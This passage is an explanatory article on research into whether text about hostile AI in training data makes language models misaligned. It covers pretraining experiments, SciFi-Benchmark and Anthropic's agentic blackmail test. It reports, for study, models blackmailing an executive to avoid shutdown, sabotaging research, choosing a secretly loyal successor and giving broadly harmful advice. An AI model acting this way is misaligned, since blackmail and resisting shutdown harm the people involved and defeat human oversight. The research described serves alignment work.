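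Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 had written from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned action and a misaligned one. In one question, based on the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 designs Agent-5, the model has to choose between a successor that shares its developers' goals and one that is secretly loyal to the model itself.

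Most of the questions (2,671) came from articles, podcasts and *AI 2027*, and the new documents showed AIs in similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook. The researchers wrote no documents to match these, because they wanted to see whether the lessons would carry over to questions the documents didn't cover.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The "After" results are for models that had been given the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

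| What the model read | Articles, before | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Web text with AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misaligned examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |

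Adding the aligned examples helped the most by far, and the benefit carried over to the textbook questions, so the models had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. Filtering also helped, but much less. Doing both was hardly better than adding the aligned examples alone, at least after the models had been trained as assistants.

The scores near 50 percent are harder to interpret because a model that picked at random between the two options would choose the misaligned action half the time. So would one that always picked the first option, since the researchers presented every question in both orders. Tice and colleagues report that the model trained on ordinary text had the strongest tendency to choose answers by their position. Its 45 percent therefore reflects position bias as well as any bad influence from the text, and filtering may have improved the score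 partly by reducing that bias.

### Why bad examples did so little at first

Adding misaligned examples throughout training raised the score on the article questions by only six points and had no effect on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues give no firm reason for this. The model might have learned only about the particular situations in the documents, but the researchers wrote the aligned documents in the same way, and what the model learned from those carried over to other situations. Or the web might already contain so much about hostile AI that adding more makes no difference. However, misaligned choices rose sharply on both sets of questions when the researchers added a much smaller amount of the same material, 500 million tokens, in the final 1 percent of training (last row of the table), which counts against this second explanation.

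Timing seems the most likely explanation. Shortly before the end of pretraining, the researchers switched to better-quality text while keeping the same proportion of misaligned documents, and the model's misaligned choices fell substantially soon after. The model may have been losing what it had learned from the misaligned documents, but the researchers found the drop puzzling and couldn't trace it to an error in their set-up.

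After further training, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs throughout surprisingly behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove, much as Kenneth Li and colleagues had argued about toxic text in 2025. But the model shown the bad examples at the end still behaved worse than the ordinary one. If this pattern holds for larger models, a novel about a murderous computer would do little harm in the middle of training and might even help, but it would be a poor choice near the end.

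When the researchers trained the models further on bad medical advice, reckless investment tips or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, all of them began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, including those trained on the aligned documents. One of these, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, recommended "absolute censorship".

These are also small models answering multiple-choice questions, and training was too expensive to repeat with different random starting points. GPT-5.2, a much larger commercial model, chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. It can clearly predict what the hostile machine in a story would do, but a multiple-choice test is a weak way to find out whether it would do the same without being told to.

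### Claude and the blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of the email at a fictional company, where the model could learn that an executive named Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair in up to 96 percent of runs. Models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did the same in 79 to 96 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026).

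Anthropic's researchers considered whether their own training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They came to favour another explanation, set out in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026). Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations, but in the test it was working alone with tools. They think that because Claude had little training for that situation, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI it had learned in pretraining.

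In a similar test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. Safety training had apparently taught the model how Claude behaves but done less to change how it expects other AIs to behave. The name explains only part of the problem, because the model still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude.

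To change those expectations, the researchers had a language model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories were clearly fictional and didn't concern blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them, about as much text as a hundred novels, significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests.

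In a separate experiment, a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, but this drop can't be attributed to the stories alone. Their contribution is clearer from a test that added about 12,000 stories to the other documents. These stories, which show an AI setting boundaries, coping with criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

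A fix that works doesn't show what caused the problem, though. In the same study, training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advises people on their own ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour almost to zero, but nobody would conclude that Claude had blackmailed Kyle because it had seen too few such conversations.

When the researchers trained Claude on conversations in which an AI simply turned down a chance to misbehave, the rate of misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Stories may be useful because they can give a character's reasons at length.

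### How the press reported it

Many readers learned of this work through headlines about science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) attributed the claim to the company. The Next Web went further and called the idea that stories had trained the model "true", though it later described the explanation as plausible and possibly incomplete.

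Anthropic encouraged this reading in a post on X. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, relaying a TechCrunch report, quotes the post as tracing the blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil". That phrase covers news stories, forum threads and safety research as well as novels. The technical post names science fiction, but says only that the model "most likely learned" its expectations there. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter public version, attributes the behavior to the pretrained model and gaps in later training, and doesn't name science fiction as the cause.

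On 3 October 2026, Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented science fiction as a proven cause. It also added a caveat about newer models. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test, but notes in a footnote that later models may have been trained on descriptions of the test. A model that recognizes the scenario may avoid blackmail because it has learned which response is expected.

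### Fiction alone, and indifferent machines

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether stories about well-behaved AI help. Tice and colleagues tried two collections containing only fiction. One consisted of out-of-copyright books, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to give the hero a cheerful and loyal AI companion. Both collections worked much less well than the documents written around the test's scenarios. The researchers suspect that too much of the text concerned scenery and plot, or that a small model can't apply what it learns from such stories to a decision about its own shutdown. Anthropic's stories also had little in common with its tests, and many described ordinary conversations, yet they helped. Anthropic used larger models and wrote its stories to explain the AI's reasoning, and either difference could account for the result.

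Neither study measures the harm that hostile fiction does. Anthropic added only text about good AIs. Tice and colleagues did add text about bad AIs, but it mixed several genres, and their filter removed text about Skynet along with technical papers and news about OpenAI. Isolating the effect of fiction would require training otherwise identical models on the same amount of text, one with stories about hostile machines and another with stories only about people.

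The studies also don't separate malice from indifference. Skynet and a machine that calculates digits of pi would both try to stay on, so a model that copied either one's actions would give the same answer to a question about avoiding shutdown. But if models also learn from a character's reasons, as the Claude experiments suggest, stories of indifference might teach something different. A model that had absorbed AM's attitude would be dangerous mainly to people it had a reason to resent, while one that had absorbed Clippy's might harm anyone in the way of its task. A test built around threats and grudges could easily miss the second danger. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by writing two versions of the same story with different narration.

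### What models do with familiar plots

SciFi-Benchmark, which Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, tests whether current AI models would make the same choices as fictional machines. The researchers had a language model recall the key decisions of AIs and robots in 824 works, mostly films, series and novels, and turn them into questions with several possible answers. People voted on which answers were acceptable. The fictional machines' decisions matched human judgement 21.2 percent of the time, against 79.4 percent for a current model and 95.8 percent for a model also given a written set of rules.

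So a model can be trained on hundreds of these plots without copying the machines in them. But under a prompt designed to make the model misbehave, its score without the rules fell to 23.3 percent, about as bad as the fictional machines. With the rules, it stayed above 90 percent. The benchmark tests finished models and includes none trained without science fiction, so it can't show how the fiction affected them. It also tests what a model endorses when asked, not how it acts, and Claude might well have condemned blackmail if someone had asked about it.

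### Whether writers should stop

If hostile stories do make models worse, people who write about AI takeover may be adding to the problem. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that anything it writes is "a drop in the ocean", since models already train on thousands of stories about good and bad AIs and millions about good and bad people. It expects to do much more good by getting people to think about the future. It adds that if the danger turned out to be real, companies could clean up their training data, which would be easier than getting the whole world to stop discussing alignment.

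The group has an interest in this conclusion, but the numbers mostly support it. The documents about misaligned AI that Tice and colleagues added throughout training were as long as roughly forty thousand novels, yet they had little effect. A single story could have more influence than its length suggests if it becomes famous, because summaries, reviews and jokes repeat it. Skynet, for example, appears on far more pages of training data than the script of *The Terminator* takes up. But even a famous story is a small share of the text on the web, and one more takeover scenario is unlikely to change how a model behaves.

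Companies can also counteract such stories cheaply. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 to generate a billion tokens. Adding only half that many tokens of aligned examples at the very end of training cut misaligned choices on the article questions from 45 percent to about 1 percent. Some of the benefit disappeared after the model was trained as an assistant, but it still chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text.
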